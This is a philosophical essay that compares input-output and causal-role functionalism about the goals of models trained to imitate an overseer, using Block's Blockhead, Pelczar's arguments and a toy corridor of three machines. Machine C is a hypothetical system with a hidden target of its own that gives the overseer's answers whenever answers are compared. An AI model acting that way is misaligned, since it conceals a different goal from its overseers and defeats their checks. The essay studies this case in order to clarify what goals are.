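# Input-output functionalism and causal-role functionalism about the goals of trained models

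## Blockhead, functionalism and the goals of a trained model

Functionalism is the view that a state counts as a belief, a desire or a pain because of what it does in the system that has it, regardless of what that system is made of. Input-output functionalists hold that two systems have the same mental states if they would give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. Causal-role functionalists hold that a system's internal states must also cause one another, and the outputs, in the right pattern. The standard example for separating the two views is an imaginary machine that converses sensibly by looking up every reply in a stored table. Ned Block described it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), and later writers named it Blockhead.

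The dispute has a practical side in artificial intelligence, where developers can train a model to imitate an overseer. They collect the overseer's answers to a sample of inputs, run the model on the same inputs, and adjust its internal parameters until its answers match. Suppose the overseer is a pharmacist who refuses to approve large doses of a drug because they would harm the patient, and the trained model refuses the same doses. Does the model share her goal of protecting patients, and does it refuse for the same reason?

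Imitation training settles neither question. It fixes the model's outputs on the sampled inputs, at least approximately. It leaves open the outputs on all other inputs and how the model produces any output, because the adjustments depend only on how far the model's answers differ from the overseer's. The model's refusal of a dose might result from representing the harm to the patient, from predicting what the pharmacist would say, or from applying a threshold that happens to fit her past refusals. The model's input-output profile is the complete record of its outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, including those it never receives. Further testing would reveal more of this profile, but even the whole profile would not show how the model arrived at its outputs.

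A goal here is a state or property in virtue of which a system selects actions for the outcome they lead to. An operative reason is the consideration that actually produced an action, rather than one that would merely justify it or that the system cites afterwards. Whether two systems with the same profile could differ in their goals or operative reasons depends on what it is to have a goal or a reason, which philosophers were debating long before anyone trained a large neural network.

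### Behaviourism and functionalism

Behaviourists hold that having a mental state is being disposed to behave in certain ways, and they make no claim about inner causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example that "Henry has a toothache" would mean roughly that Henry, other things being equal, tends to moan and rub his jaw.

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised the best-known objection in 1957, and Block illustrates it with the goal of getting an ice cream. A behaviourist might say that wanting an ice cream is a disposition to grasp one when it is offered. But a person who wants one will grasp it only if he doesn't mistake it for something else, such as axle grease, and doesn't care more about not owing the other person a favour. What a desire makes someone do depends on the rest of his mind, so a list of behaviours alone cannot define a single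 desire.

Functionalists include this dependence in their definition of a mental state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view, a mental state's identity depends on its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. In a deliberately simple version, pain is the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to cause a belief that something is wrong, a desire for relief, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing. On this definition, anything with a state in that role is in pain, whether the state occurs in nerve fibres or in silicon.

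Hilary Putnam gave the idea an early and exact form in the 1960s. He compared a mind to a computer whose whole operation fits in a table of instructions, each specifying that if the machine is in state *Sᵢ* and receives input *Iⱼ*, it goes into state *Sₖ* and produces output *Oₗ*. Believing that it will rain is then a tendency to take an umbrella after hearing the forecast if the machine is also in the state of wanting to stay dry, not simply whenever it hears the forecast.

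David Lewis, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's, later showed how to define many mental states at once. One writes down a theory of how the states cause behaviour and each other, then replaces every mental word with a variable. For pain the result looks like this:

∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (injury tends to cause x, and x tends to cause y, z, w and wincing)

The variables y, z and w replace the words for the belief, the desire and the anxiety, so no mental words remain. A creature has pain and the other three states if it has inner states with these causes and effects. A full theory would add more causes and effects for each state.

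### How Block's machine works

Block accepted that Chisholm and Geach had refuted behaviourism about desires. He argued instead against behaviourism about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason, not cleverness. Many people had drawn such a view from Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

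Block improved the view before attacking it. Human judges are a poor measure of intelligence because they are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program, about two hundred lines long, picked out key words and turned "you" into "me", yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply in purely behavioural terms. He also replaced the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so, since a paralysed person, or one with a motive for acting stupid, is still intelligent. The resulting neo-Turing Test conception defines intelligence (strictly, conversational intelligence) as the capacity to give sensible verbal responses to any sequence of verbal stimuli, "whatever they may be".

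The usual counterexamples do not refute this definition. A good actor can show pain without feeling it, but it is hard to see how anything could perfectly pretend to be intelligent without being intelligent, and Block set out to describe something that could.

Block's machine has a string-searching form and a tree-searching form. The string-searching form starts from the set of all strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour or less. This set is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of typable words. A team of programmers selects the strings that read as conversations in which at least one party talks sensibly, and records them on tape. To keep the replies consistent, they might choose a particular character, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, and write what she would say. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the recorded strings that begin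 with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

In the tree-searching form, the programmers write one reply to each possible opening sentence. Below each reply, they add a branch for everything the interrogator might type next, write one reply to each of those, and so on. A conversation is a path down the tree from the top.

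McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, showed that the list and tree forms are equivalent, since each entry in a suitable list corresponds to one position in the tree. The tree contains only one reply at each point, so the interrogator's sentences alone are enough to find the current position. He also noticed that the table must store the timing of each keystroke along with the text. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would become suspicious of a machine that answered both at the same speed.

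Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and put it there. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the character of the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. He wrote that the machine's processing lacks the necessary "richness", but admitted that he could not say much about what that richness is.

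The argument applies to physical behaviour as well as typed conversation. An intelligent being could have senses of limited resolution, like a camera that outputs grids of black and white dots. Only finitely many sequences of such pictures can occur in a given time, so programmers could in principle list them all and store a movement for each. The resulting robot would use lookup to act as a person would in every situation. According to McDermott, almost everyone who hears the argument agrees with Block. McDermott disagrees because he thinks the table might be an optimised version of an intelligent program.

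### The size of the table, and why it does not matter to the argument

Block made a rough estimate of the number of strings. The psychologist George Miller had put the number of grammatical English sentences of 20 words at about 10³⁰. Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily" in his own words, that 10¹⁵ of them also have a coherent meaning. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives

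(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. This counts every sequence of meaningful sentences, including those that make no sense as conversations. The tree is much smaller, because only the interrogator's sentences multiply the branches. If the interrogator types 50 of the 100, the same figures give (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ complete paths. That is still hopeless as engineering. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, later calculated how much information space and time can hold and transmit, and he reports the result in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015): a memorising machine could pass a Turing Test of no more than a few seconds.

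Block anticipated this kind of objection. His machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If a triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides, then no such figure could fail to be a triangle, however large or hard to draw. Likewise, if intelligence were the capacity to respond sensibly, nothing could have that capacity and lack intelligence. One coherent description of something that has the capacity but lacks intelligence therefore refutes the definition, even if the thing described would not fit in the universe.

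A defender could retreat to the claim that the link between intelligence and sensible responses is a law of nature, so an impossible machine would not be a counterexample. Block answered that if his machine breaks any laws, they are laws of physics about how densely matter can store information. A law linking intelligence to conversation would belong to psychology, and human psychology could stay the same in a world where matter stored far more. He also thought that smaller versions might be buildable, such as one limited to the 850 words of Basic English, or one that only had to converse as well as a bored and distracted person.

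Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, agrees that Block's machine is conceivable, and hence that passing the Turing test does not logically guarantee intelligence. He argues that a pass can still amount to a statistical proof of intelligence, given very weak assumptions about what can physically exist. This is compatible with Block's argument, which is about what intelligence consists in rather than what a pass is evidence for.

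The same distinction applies to the pharmacist's model. Its matching answers might be strong evidence that it shares her goal, even if giving those answers is not the same as sharing the goal. The strength of that evidence depends on the mechanisms that training tends to produce in real networks, few of which anyone would expect to be pure lookup tables. Blockhead is useful for finding out what somebody means by "goal", but not for finding out what those mechanisms are.

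### What the two functionalisms imply about Blockhead

Pelczar (2026), in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, states both functionalisms and tests them on a Blockhead with a body. Surgeons remove a person's brain and connect the nerves by radio to a computer running a huge workbook of spreadsheets. Each row lists a code for a possible state of the body's senses, a code for a state of its muscles, and the number of another sheet. The computer finds the code for what the senses are registering, sends out the muscle code beside it, and opens the sheet whose number is listed in that row. The sheets are filled in so that the body behaves, and would behave in any circumstances, exactly as it would have with the brain in place. The sheet numbers are essential because with only one sheet, the same input would always give the same output, and the body could never learn anything.

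| View | What settles a system's mental states | Verdict on Blockhead |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Its dispositions to behave | It has a mind like the original person's |
| Input-output functionalism | Its input-output profile | It has a mind like the original person's |
| Causal-role functionalism | The causal relations of its internal states to inputs, outputs and one another | It has no mind |

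Behaviourists and input-output functionalists agree about Blockhead, but for different reasons. A behaviourist considers only what the body is disposed to do. An input-output functionalist requires that something govern the body, a brain or computer with its own inputs and outputs, but holds that it doesn't matter how those inputs and outputs are connected. Pelczar defends a version of this view about beliefs, desires and intelligence, arguing that these are whatever is primarily responsible for our behaviour and that the brain's input-output features fit that description. The two positions differ little for a language model, because its behaviour just is its output.

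Pelczar calls causal-role functionalism "mainstream functionalism". Its supporters hold that two systems with the same internal organisation have the same mental states, and that a system could share a person's whole input-output profile and have no mental states at all. They have to object that beliefs and desires cause one another and the body's movements in a pattern that Blockhead's spreadsheets do not match. They cannot object that Blockhead has no internal states, since the open spreadsheet is one, and the workbook has the same format as Putnam's table of instructions: current state, input, output, next state.

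The labels need some care when applied to individual philosophers. Causal-role functionalists often use Block's machine in their arguments, but Block was not one of them, and he hoped that his argument would encourage people who doubted functionalism of any kind. Pelczar counts Lewis as an input-output functionalist, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis's method of definition includes relations among mental states as well as inputs and outputs.

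Block wrote about intelligence, but both kinds of functionalism also apply directly to goals, which are a narrower matter. If Blockhead's body crosses the road to buy bread, an input-output functionalist will say that it wants bread, as the original person would have, while a causal-role functionalist will say that it wants nothing.

### Three machines in a corridor

Blockhead differs from a person in so many ways that it is hard to see which difference is relevant to goals. A much smaller case is easier to inspect.

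A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5. A machine stands in one of them and a lamp stands in one of them, possibly the same one. The machine receives two numbers, its own position *m* and the lamp's position *l*, so there are 5 × 5 = 25 possible inputs. It then moves one step towards the lamp, or stays where it is if it has reached it:

- if *l* > *m*, it steps right (10 inputs);
- if *l* < *m*, it steps left (10 inputs);
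- if *l* = *m*, it stays (5 inputs).

The machine keeps no memory of earlier steps, so these 25 answers make up its entire input-output profile. Imitation training on 20 of the inputs would leave five answers open. Each could be any of three outputs, so 3⁵ = 243 different profiles would fit the training data perfectly. To set that problem aside, suppose somebody has checked three machines on all 25 inputs, and each gives the right answer every time.

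Machine A is a small Blockhead that stores the 25 answers. Given the input (2, 4), it looks up the entry for (2, 4), which is "right", and steps right.

Machine B has an internal variable, its target. It copies the lamp's position into the target, compares the target with its own position and steps towards the target. Given (2, 4), it sets the target to 4 and steps right because 4 is greater than 2.

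Machine C also has a target, but it is always cell 5, wherever the lamp is. C contains a model of B, which it uses to work out what B would do, and it follows the rule "give B's answer whenever answers are compared". The rule covers all 25 inputs. Given (2, 4), C works out that B would step right, so it steps right. B's answer would also serve C's own target on 11 of the inputs, but not on the other 14. For example, with the machine in cell 3 and the lamp in cell 1, C's target lies to the right, but B's answer is "left", so C steps left.

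Let B be the overseer, and let A and C be two models that imitation training might have produced. All three would give the same answer to any question about where to step. An input-output functionalist must therefore say that they all have the same goal, presumably to reach the lamp, if machines this simple have goals at all. A causal-role functionalist can say that only B has that goal. Nothing in A functions as a target. C has a target other than the lamp, and the lamp's position affects C's steps only through C's model of B.

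C is also an awkward case for the causal-role functionalist. Its builder called one of its variables a target, but a name does not give a variable a causal role, and this variable makes no difference to what C does on any of the 25 inputs.

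## The case that matching inputs and outputs is enough

An input-output functionalist can say that Machine C's idle target has no bearing on what C wants. Pelczar defends this way of thinking in detail in a 2026 paper, published in *Synthese* according to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers.

Pelczar holds that having a belief or a desire just is having certain input-output properties. His claim about conscious experience is weaker, but only the claim about cognition matters for goals. He separates cognition from experience using the philosophers' zombie, an imagined physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. He defines cognitive properties as the mental properties that the person and the zombie share, such as liking tofu or believing that the Earth is flat.

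### The part that controls the body

The relevant properties belong to the brain, or to whatever else controls the body. A brain's input surface is the sensory neurons that the body acts on directly, and its output surface is the motor neurons that act directly on the body. The internal wiring connects the two. In an artificial neural network, the counterparts are the input layer, the output layer and the hidden layers. A brain's input-output properties are the states of its two surfaces and the way the output surface depends on earlier states of the input surface. Two brains could share all these properties and have entirely different internal wiring.

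Input-output functionalism differs from behaviourism on who has beliefs and desires. A completely paralysed person and a brain kept alive in a vat have no dispositions to move or speak, so a strict behaviourist has to say that they believe and want nothing. An input-output functionalist can say that both keep their beliefs and desires, because their output surfaces still depend on their input surfaces as before. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a chapter of their textbook on the philosophy of mind, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson (2007) describe a case in which behaviourism is too generous. Puppeteers acting from a distance produce all of Jane's normal-seeming behaviour. A behaviourist might grant her a mind like ours, but an input-output functionalist would not, because the causes of her behaviour lie outside her.

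Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reject input-output functionalism, but they explain its appeal with the example of an amplifier. Anything that reliably turns a signal into a correspondingly bigger one is an amplifier, however it does the job, and perhaps anything that reliably turns inputs into the right outputs likewise has a mind.

An input-output functionalist can also accept that goals are internal states. Pelczar allows that a person's desire might be a state of her whole brain, including its wiring, as long as the state's input-output properties are what make it that desire. The pharmacist and a perfect imitation of her would then both want to protect patients, even if their internal states had only those properties in common.

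### The causal argument

People ordinarily explain what someone does by what she believes and wants, and Pelczar's first argument builds on this practice. He calls behaviour "mindlike" if we normally treat it as evidence of a mental state, and he applies the word to dispositions in the same way. Dispositions are the better evidence. An atheist playing a believer on stage behaves like a believer, but he is still disposed to deny that God exists once he is off it. In paraphrase, the argument is:

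- **C1.** A person's cognitive features are whichever features are primarily responsible for her mindlike behaviour and dispositions.
- **C2.** Input-output features of her brain are primarily responsible for these.
- **C3.** Therefore her cognitive features are input-output features of her brain.

"Primarily responsible" means that the features typically cause the behaviour and sustain the dispositions directly, rather than through something else they cause.

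Pelczar offers C1 as a summary of platitudes. He claims only that it is true, not that it is a necessary truth or that anyone could know it by reflection alone. A causal-role functionalist can object that he has summarised only some of the platitudes. We also ordinarily think that wanting to protect patients makes a pharmacist wonder about a patient's kidneys and feel uneasy about a doubtful prescription, whether or not she acts on these thoughts. Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists identify mental states partly by their causal relations to other mental states. If platitudes settle what a desire is, the ones about its effects on the rest of the mind should count too.

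Pelczar accepts that C1 would be in trouble if an opponent could show that cognition requires more than the right input-output properties. He considers four candidates (later dispositions depending in a certain way on earlier ones, reasoning, efficiency and data compression) and argues that none of them is a further requirement.

He calls C2 uncontroversial, apart from some reflexes. He argues that the wiring affects the body only through the brain's input-output properties, so different wiring with those properties would have given the body the same dispositions. That is true, but it shows only that the wiring is replaceable. If someone lights a fire with a match, the match caused the fire, even if a lighter would have worked just as well. Similarly, machine B stepped right because it compared a stored target with its own position, even though machine A would have stepped right without comparing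 anything.

C2 is therefore more convincing about dispositions than about particular actions. This matters for operative reasons, which seem to depend on what happened between input and output. An input-output functionalist could answer that harm to the patient was the pharmacist's reason because she would have approved the prescription if the dose had been safe, and that is a fact about her profile. This answer works whenever two possible reasons would lead to different outputs for at least one input, but it can't distinguish B from C, whose outputs never differ.

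### The evolutionary argument

Pelczar's second argument is about why brains exist:

- **E1.** The main properties that our brains owe to evolution are cognitive properties.
- **E2.** The main properties that our brains owe to evolution are those by which they give our bodies advantageous behavioural dispositions.
- **E3.** Therefore our cognitive properties are the properties by which our brains give our bodies these dispositions.
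- **E4.** The properties by which our brains do this are their input-output properties.
- **E5.** Therefore our cognitive properties are input-output properties.

The reasoning is that genes for building a brain spread mainly when the brain makes the body behave in ways that help those genes spread. A change in wiring that left every movement the same would bring little advantage. It might save energy or make the brain more durable, but these benefits matter for every organ, so they don't explain why brains differ from lungs. Pelczar adds that if durability and efficiency had been the main drivers of evolution, life would never have got beyond the hardiest microbes.

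One objection to E2 is that the brain stem controls breathing and the hypothalamus regulates temperature, and neither function has much to do with behaviour. Pelczar replies by restricting the first two premises to properties unconnected with such automatic functions. He thinks E4 should be uncontroversial, for the same reason as C2.

Pelczar expects more resistance to E1. A causal-role functionalist can say that cognition is how the brain produces advantageous behaviour, rather than the fact that it does. In a cold climate, for example, natural selection favours thick fur because it keeps an animal warm, but having thick fur is not the same as keeping warm, since a layer of fat could do the same job. The theory of natural selection is compatible with wanting and planning being like the fur, as properties of the wiring that evolution favoured for their effects, or like keeping warm, as input-output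 properties, which is what Pelczar believes.

Pelczar concedes most of this. He writes that the argument does not "incontrovertibly favor" his conclusion, and that it succeeds only if his opponents lack good reasons to think particular kinds of wiring are necessary. So neither argument establishes input-output functionalism on its own, but together they make it a reasonable position if the case for an internal requirement fails.

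### From natural selection to training

Pelczar applies the evolutionary argument only to evolved brains. It is natural to try extending the argument to trained models, because training also selects on outputs.

The counterparts of E2 and E4 look stronger for a model than for a brain. Imitation training adjusts a model based only on its answers, and a language model doesn't have to regulate a heartbeat. Developers may also penalise large parameters or limit the size of the network. Like a brain's need to save energy, these pressures favour some ways of producing the answers over others without determining what the answers should be.

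The counterpart of E1 is the premise that the main properties a model owes to training are cognitive properties, including goals. This premise has much less support than E1. Almost everyone agrees that human brains think, and that thinking is a large part of what they are for. We can't assume the same of the pharmacist's model, because whether it has goals is the question at issue. Without the premise, the argument shows only that training gave the model certain input-output properties, which a causal-role functionalist would accept.

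Selection also acts only on the outputs that a system actually gives. Training on 20 of the 25 corridor inputs favours every profile that is right on those 20, even one that is wrong on the other five. If a model's goal is whatever training selected, models with any of these profiles have the same goal. But training selected only part of what the goal depends on if the goal depends on the whole profile. Similarly, natural selection never acted on our ancestors' responses to situations they did not meet.

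We can't tell which goal a system has from what it was selected for. Sexual desire spread because it tends to produce children, yet people can want sex without wanting children. Training might similarly favour a model because its answers match a pharmacist's, without giving it the goal of matching them.

Pelczar touches on training in a footnote about a 2023 report on machine consciousness by Patrick Butlin and eighteen co-authors. They remarked that developers can train AI systems to mimic people even though the systems work very differently inside. Pelczar calls this the closest they come to an argument against more liberal views such as his own. An input-output functionalist can accept this fact about training but deny that the internal difference has anything to do with what the system believes or wants.

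### Four versions of the view

If desires are input-output properties, a functionalist still has to say which ones. Pelczar distinguishes four ways of specifying these properties and defends the fourth.

Neo-behaviourist functionalists would say that a desire is whatever brain state actually sustains the matching bodily dispositions. Pelczar doesn't know of anybody who has held this view. The view has the same problem with paralysis as behaviourism, since a paralysed person's brain sustains no bodily dispositions.

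Black box functionalists require only that the state have the power to sustain the dispositions. Pelczar finds this view in David Armstrong, who described a mental state as a state of a person "apt" for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour. A paralysed person's brain still has such powers. But brains have too many of them, as Pelczar shows with a case he adapts from Lewis. Joe is sane and behaves sanely. Surgeons then reconnect his brain to his body differently, so that his body behaves as an insane person's would. His brain hasn't changed, so it is hard to believe that he has gone mad. But his brain now produces insane behaviour, so it must have had the power to do so all along. On the black box view, he was therefore insane before the operation. By the same reasoning, everyone would have the beliefs and desires that correspond to every possible way of connecting their brain to their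 body.

The same thing could happen to the pharmacist's model if an engineer swapped the wires between it and a dispensing machine, so that the output "refuse" released the drug. The swap would change nothing inside the model. If having a goal were having the power to sustain the matching behaviour, then even before the swap the model would have had both the goal of releasing dangerous doses and the goal of withholding them.

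Lewisian functionalists avoid this by asking what a state normally does in its owner's population. Joe's brain state normally goes with sane behaviour in human beings, so he is sane before and after the operation. Pelczar finds a precursor of this idea in Armstrong's own analysis of having a goal, which appeals to what a brain state does "in normal circumstances". Pelczar objects by imagining that atoms happen to form a person whose brain is exactly like Pelczar's but has unusual connections to its body, like Joe's. Pelczar believes that voles are mammals, but this person behaves as if they were lizards. Since he is the only member of his population, whatever his states do in him is normal. Lewis's theory therefore implies that he believes voles are lizards, although his brain is exactly like Pelczar's. If the atoms had formed a paralysed person instead, the theory would imply that she believed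 nothing. The theory also couldn't settle whether a state is a belief or a desire if it acts as a belief in half the members of a species and as a desire in the other half.

For trained models, it isn't even clear what the population would be. It could be all copies of one model, all models of one design, or all models trained on the same data.

Lewis's definitions also include relations among mental states, as the formula for pain shows, so Pelczar's classification of him as an input-output functionalist is disputable. Someone could accept Lewis's appeal to what is normal in a population and still require internal states to cause one another in the right pattern. That position would not be input-output functionalism, but Pelczar's objections about populations would apply to it too.

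Pelczar calls his own version perimetric functionalism. It identifies beliefs and desires with input-output properties that a brain has intrinsically, meaning that it could have them even if nothing else existed. These include the activation states of its input and output elements, and dispositions that he prefers to express as conditional probabilities:

Pr(output surface is in state *Sₒ* at the next moment | input surface is in state *Sᵢ* now, and the brain survives) = *x*, where *x* is high

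These dispositions can change over time. Block, in *What Is Functionalism*, describes an automaton that receives 1s and 0s and announces whether it has seen an odd or an even number of 1s. The same input, a 1, makes it say "Odd" after an even number of 1s and "Even" after an odd number. Block's table describes this with two internal states, but an input-output functionalist can describe it as a change in how the device would respond to its next inputs. That description leaves open how many internal states the device has, since a device with four could go through the same changes. On Pelczar's view, gaining or losing a belief is a change of this kind in a much larger system.

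Perimetric functionalism handles all the earlier cases. The paralysed person and the brain in the vat keep their beliefs, Joe stays sane, and the person the atoms form believes whatever Pelczar believes. The model with the swapped wires keeps whatever goal it had but now fails to achieve it.

Pelczar admits that perimetric functionalism, his own theory, has a weakness. A behaviourist can say that anything that behaves in the right way has a mind, but a perimetric functionalist has to start from his own case and extend it to other systems that resemble him. Pelczar imagines finding an abandoned spacecraft full of living alien brains in vats, whose wiring and input-output properties are both unlike anything known. We could not use his theory to work out what those brains want. Interpretivists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make its behaviour intelligible by certain norms.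 They don't face this problem in the same form, but theirs is a separate view that starts from behaviour.

This drawback is serious for language models. A language model's input and output elements handle pieces of text, while the pharmacist's handle signals to and from her nerves, so their perimetric properties can be similar but not identical. Pelczar doesn't try to say how similar they must be. He also thinks we can't yet judge whether existing language models have beliefs and desires.

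### Deep brain double-switching

Suppose neuroscientists have found a part of your brain, X, that is in one state exactly when you believe some claim and in another exactly when you believe the opposite. While you believe the opposite, they flip X into the first state and simultaneously alter its connections so that the flip has no effect on the rest of your brain. Pelczar calls this deep brain double-switching. X is now in the state that has always accompanied belief in the claim, but your input-output properties haven't changed, so Pelczar has to say that your belief hasn't changed either.

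He replies with the example of a magnet attached to a wooden dowel. Twisting the dowel spins the magnet, which produces an electrical field. If the dowel comes loose, it can turn without spinning the magnet, but somebody who had only seen the two attached might think that twisting the dowel was enough to produce a field. Similarly, X has accompanied the belief only in brains where X had its usual effects, so we have no good reason to think that X's state would be enough for the belief without those effects.

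The reply succeeds against an argument from correlation. But it doesn't independently support input-output functionalism, because in ordinary brains the wiring and the input-output properties also occur together. Pelczar similarly says that comparing the brains of intelligent animal species can't decide between the two functionalisms, because those brains have both similar wiring and similar input-output properties.

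The comparison with the magnet is also incomplete. Anyone can loosen the dowel and measure the field, but no outside observer could measure whether the double switch had changed your belief, since you would say and do the same things either way. Pelczar accepts this, and argues that if you seemed to notice a change yourself, you would probably be mistaken, just as a car's temperature gauge gives a wrong reading when its thermometer has come loose from the engine. He needn't concede that you could even seem to notice a change, because on his view a belief about your own beliefs is also an input-output property, so the double switch couldn't have changed it either.

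A causal-role functionalist can agree with him about this case. After the switch, X no longer affects your inferences, desires or actions, so it no longer does what a belief does. The case is a problem only for someone who identifies the belief with X regardless of X's effects. A case separates the two functionalisms only if it changes the causal relations among internal states while preserving the input-output profile, as Blockhead does.

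Machine B allows a simpler double switch. When the lamp is in cell 4 and B is in cell 2, an engineer changes B's target variable from 4 to 1 and connects B's comparison directly to the lamp's position, so B still steps right. An observer who read B's goal from the variable would think its goal was to reach cell 1, and both kinds of functionalist would have grounds to disagree.

### The price of granting Blockhead a mind

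An input-output functionalist has to accept that Blockhead believes, wants and understands everything that the original person did. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think this refutes the view. They compare Blockhead to someone who plays very good chess without being good at it, because she looks up each move on a chart where grandmasters have written the best response to every possible move. Likewise, someone who can find a square root only by looking it up in a table doesn't fully understand what a square root is. They argue that an embodied Blockhead, the twin of a man named Jones, similarly gets no understanding from a chip that stores all of Jones's possible responses. They find this especially damaging because intelligence, unlike pain, has no special feeling, so an input-output account ought to be most plausible for intelligence.

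The chess player differs from Jones's twin in a way that weakens the comparison. If someone asks her why she moved her bishop, or takes her chart away, she will not respond as a grandmaster would. Her input-output profile differs from a grandmaster's, so an input-output functionalist can also say that she doesn't understand the game. Jones's twin would respond to every question and every setback exactly as Jones would. None of the familiar examples of people who look things up is a case where the whole profile matches but understanding is missing. The examples therefore don't support the judgement that the twin has no mind, though many people find that judgement compelling without them.

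An input-output functionalist can avoid calling the typing version of Blockhead intelligent by denying that it has the right outputs. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block's 1981 paper, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson make the related point that a system that only exchanges typed sentences doesn't understand the word "book", because it can't respond to a book. An input-output functionalist who counted only inputs from the world and actions in it could therefore deny that the typing machine understands anything. But this doesn't help with an embodied Blockhead, whose movements match a person's in every situation.

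Defenders could also limit the view to systems that the laws of nature allow, a retreat that Block anticipated. The most general form of input-output functionalism, as Pelczar states it, makes only this limited claim. But Pelczar goes further and identifies cognitive properties with input-output properties, so he accepts that Blockhead would have a mind if it existed. The limit would not exclude every lookup table anyway, since anyone could build machine A.

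An input-output functionalist must accept that if the model's profile matched the pharmacist's in every relevant respect, the model would want what she wants, whatever its internal states were like. The functionalist can still say, however, that a model has a different goal if it refuses dangerous doses in every test but would approve them under some untested condition, because its profile then differs from hers.

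### What the view implies about machines A, B and C

Because the three corridor machines share a profile, an input-output functionalist must attribute the same goals to them. If B wants to reach the lamp, so do A and C. Whether B wants anything is a separate question, which on Pelczar's version depends on whether its profile of 25 answers sufficiently resembles that of a creature known to have desires. A profile this small may not.

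C's target of cell 5 does not count as one of C's goals. It is like the dowel once it comes loose from the magnet, or X after the double switch.

An input-output functionalist may still have reason to look inside C. Pelczar describes Nestor, a being whose body is just like the actor Jackie Chan's. Signals from Nestor's senses pass through one device into a brain exactly like yours, and that brain's outputs pass through another device to the muscles. Together, the two devices have the input-output properties of Chan's brain. Pelczar says there are two agents here. One has Chan's beliefs and desires, while the other has yours and is badly mistaken about its surroundings. A system can therefore contain a smaller system with a mind of its own, and the two can want different things.

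C also contains a smaller system, its model of B. That model gives B's answers to all 25 inputs, so it has the same goal as B and as C itself. The target variable does not respond to inputs, so it has no comparable profile. Suppose, however, that C's builder added a component that computed the step towards cell 5 for every input, and that C did not use the result. This component would answer "right" on 20 inputs and "stay" on the other five. Like the brain of a paralysed person, it would keep its input-output properties even though its outputs led to no movement. If machines this simple can have goals, an input-output functionalist who accepts Pelczar's treatment of Nestor could say that the component wants to reach cell 5, while C as a whole wants to reach the lamp.

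## The case that internal causal roles must match

Input-output functionalists can disregard C's idle target because nothing C does depends on it. Causal-role functionalists may well agree about the target, but they reject this reasoning. In their view, a desire must affect beliefs and other desires inside a mind, so a system with no states that do this has no desires, however it behaves.

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block contrasts behaviourist and functionalist accounts of what it takes to desire some outcome G. A behaviourist says that a system desires G if and only if a certain set of conditionals of the form "It will emit O given I" is true of it. A functionalist says that all of these conditionals could be true of a system that doesn't desire G, because desiring G also depends on whether the system has internal states with certain causal relations to one another and to inputs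 and outputs. Block aimed this contrast at behaviourism, but it applies equally to input-output functionalism, which requires only that the cause of the outputs lie inside the system.

Three kinds of conditional show what the functionalist is adding:

1. If input I occurs, the system emits output O.
2. If the system is in state S and input I occurs, it emits O.
3. If the system is in state S and input I occurs, it emits O and goes into state S′.

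In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block described dispositions with conditionals that link inputs to outputs, and capacities with conditionals in which the output also depends on internal states. A functional definition needs conditionals that also state which internal states result, because mental states cause other mental states as well as behaviour. Blockhead's spreadsheets satisfy conditionals of this kind too, so the definition has to require a particular pattern of internal states.

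Pelczar gives the view an official statement with two parts. In paraphrase:

- **M1.** As a matter of natural law at least, systems with the same internal organisation have the same mental properties, and systems with similar organisation have correspondingly similar ones.
- **M2.** The laws of nature allow a system without a mind to have the same input-output profile as a system with one.

An input-output functionalist can accept that systems with the same organisation have the same mental properties, because organisation includes the links to inputs and outputs, and so systems that share it also share a profile. The two views disagree about M2, but M2 covers only the case where the mind is missing. The pharmacist's model might instead have her profile but a different goal. To make sense of that possibility, a causal-role functionalist needs definitions of particular desires.

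### Defining beliefs and desires together

Lewis held in *Identity Theory* (1966) that the defining feature of any kind of experience is its causal role, "its syndrome of most typical causes and effects". Defining beliefs and desires this way seems circular, because the effects of each depend on the other.

Block's example of a drinks machine shows why the circularity is harmless. A Coke costs ten cents, and the machine accepts five-cent nickels and ten-cent dimes.

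| Input | In state S₁ | In state S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing and goes to S₂ | Gives a Coke and goes to S₁ |
| Dime | Gives a Coke and stays in S₁ | Gives a Coke and a nickel and goes to S₁ |

The table describes S₁ and S₂ partly by their relation to each other, but anyone can still check whether a given machine has two states that fit the description. One could crudely call S₁ wanting a dime and S₂ wanting a nickel, although Block adds that no functionalist would claim a drinks machine wants anything.

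In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis explained how to define a theory's terms together. He imagined a detective who tells a story about X, Y and Z as if his listeners knew who they were. It would make little difference if he began with "There exist X, Y and Z such that" and then told the same story. That version is the Ramsey sentence of the original. If the listeners later learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, they know who X, Y and Z are. The story can describe X by what he did with Y, and Y by what he did with X, because it picks out all three people at once.

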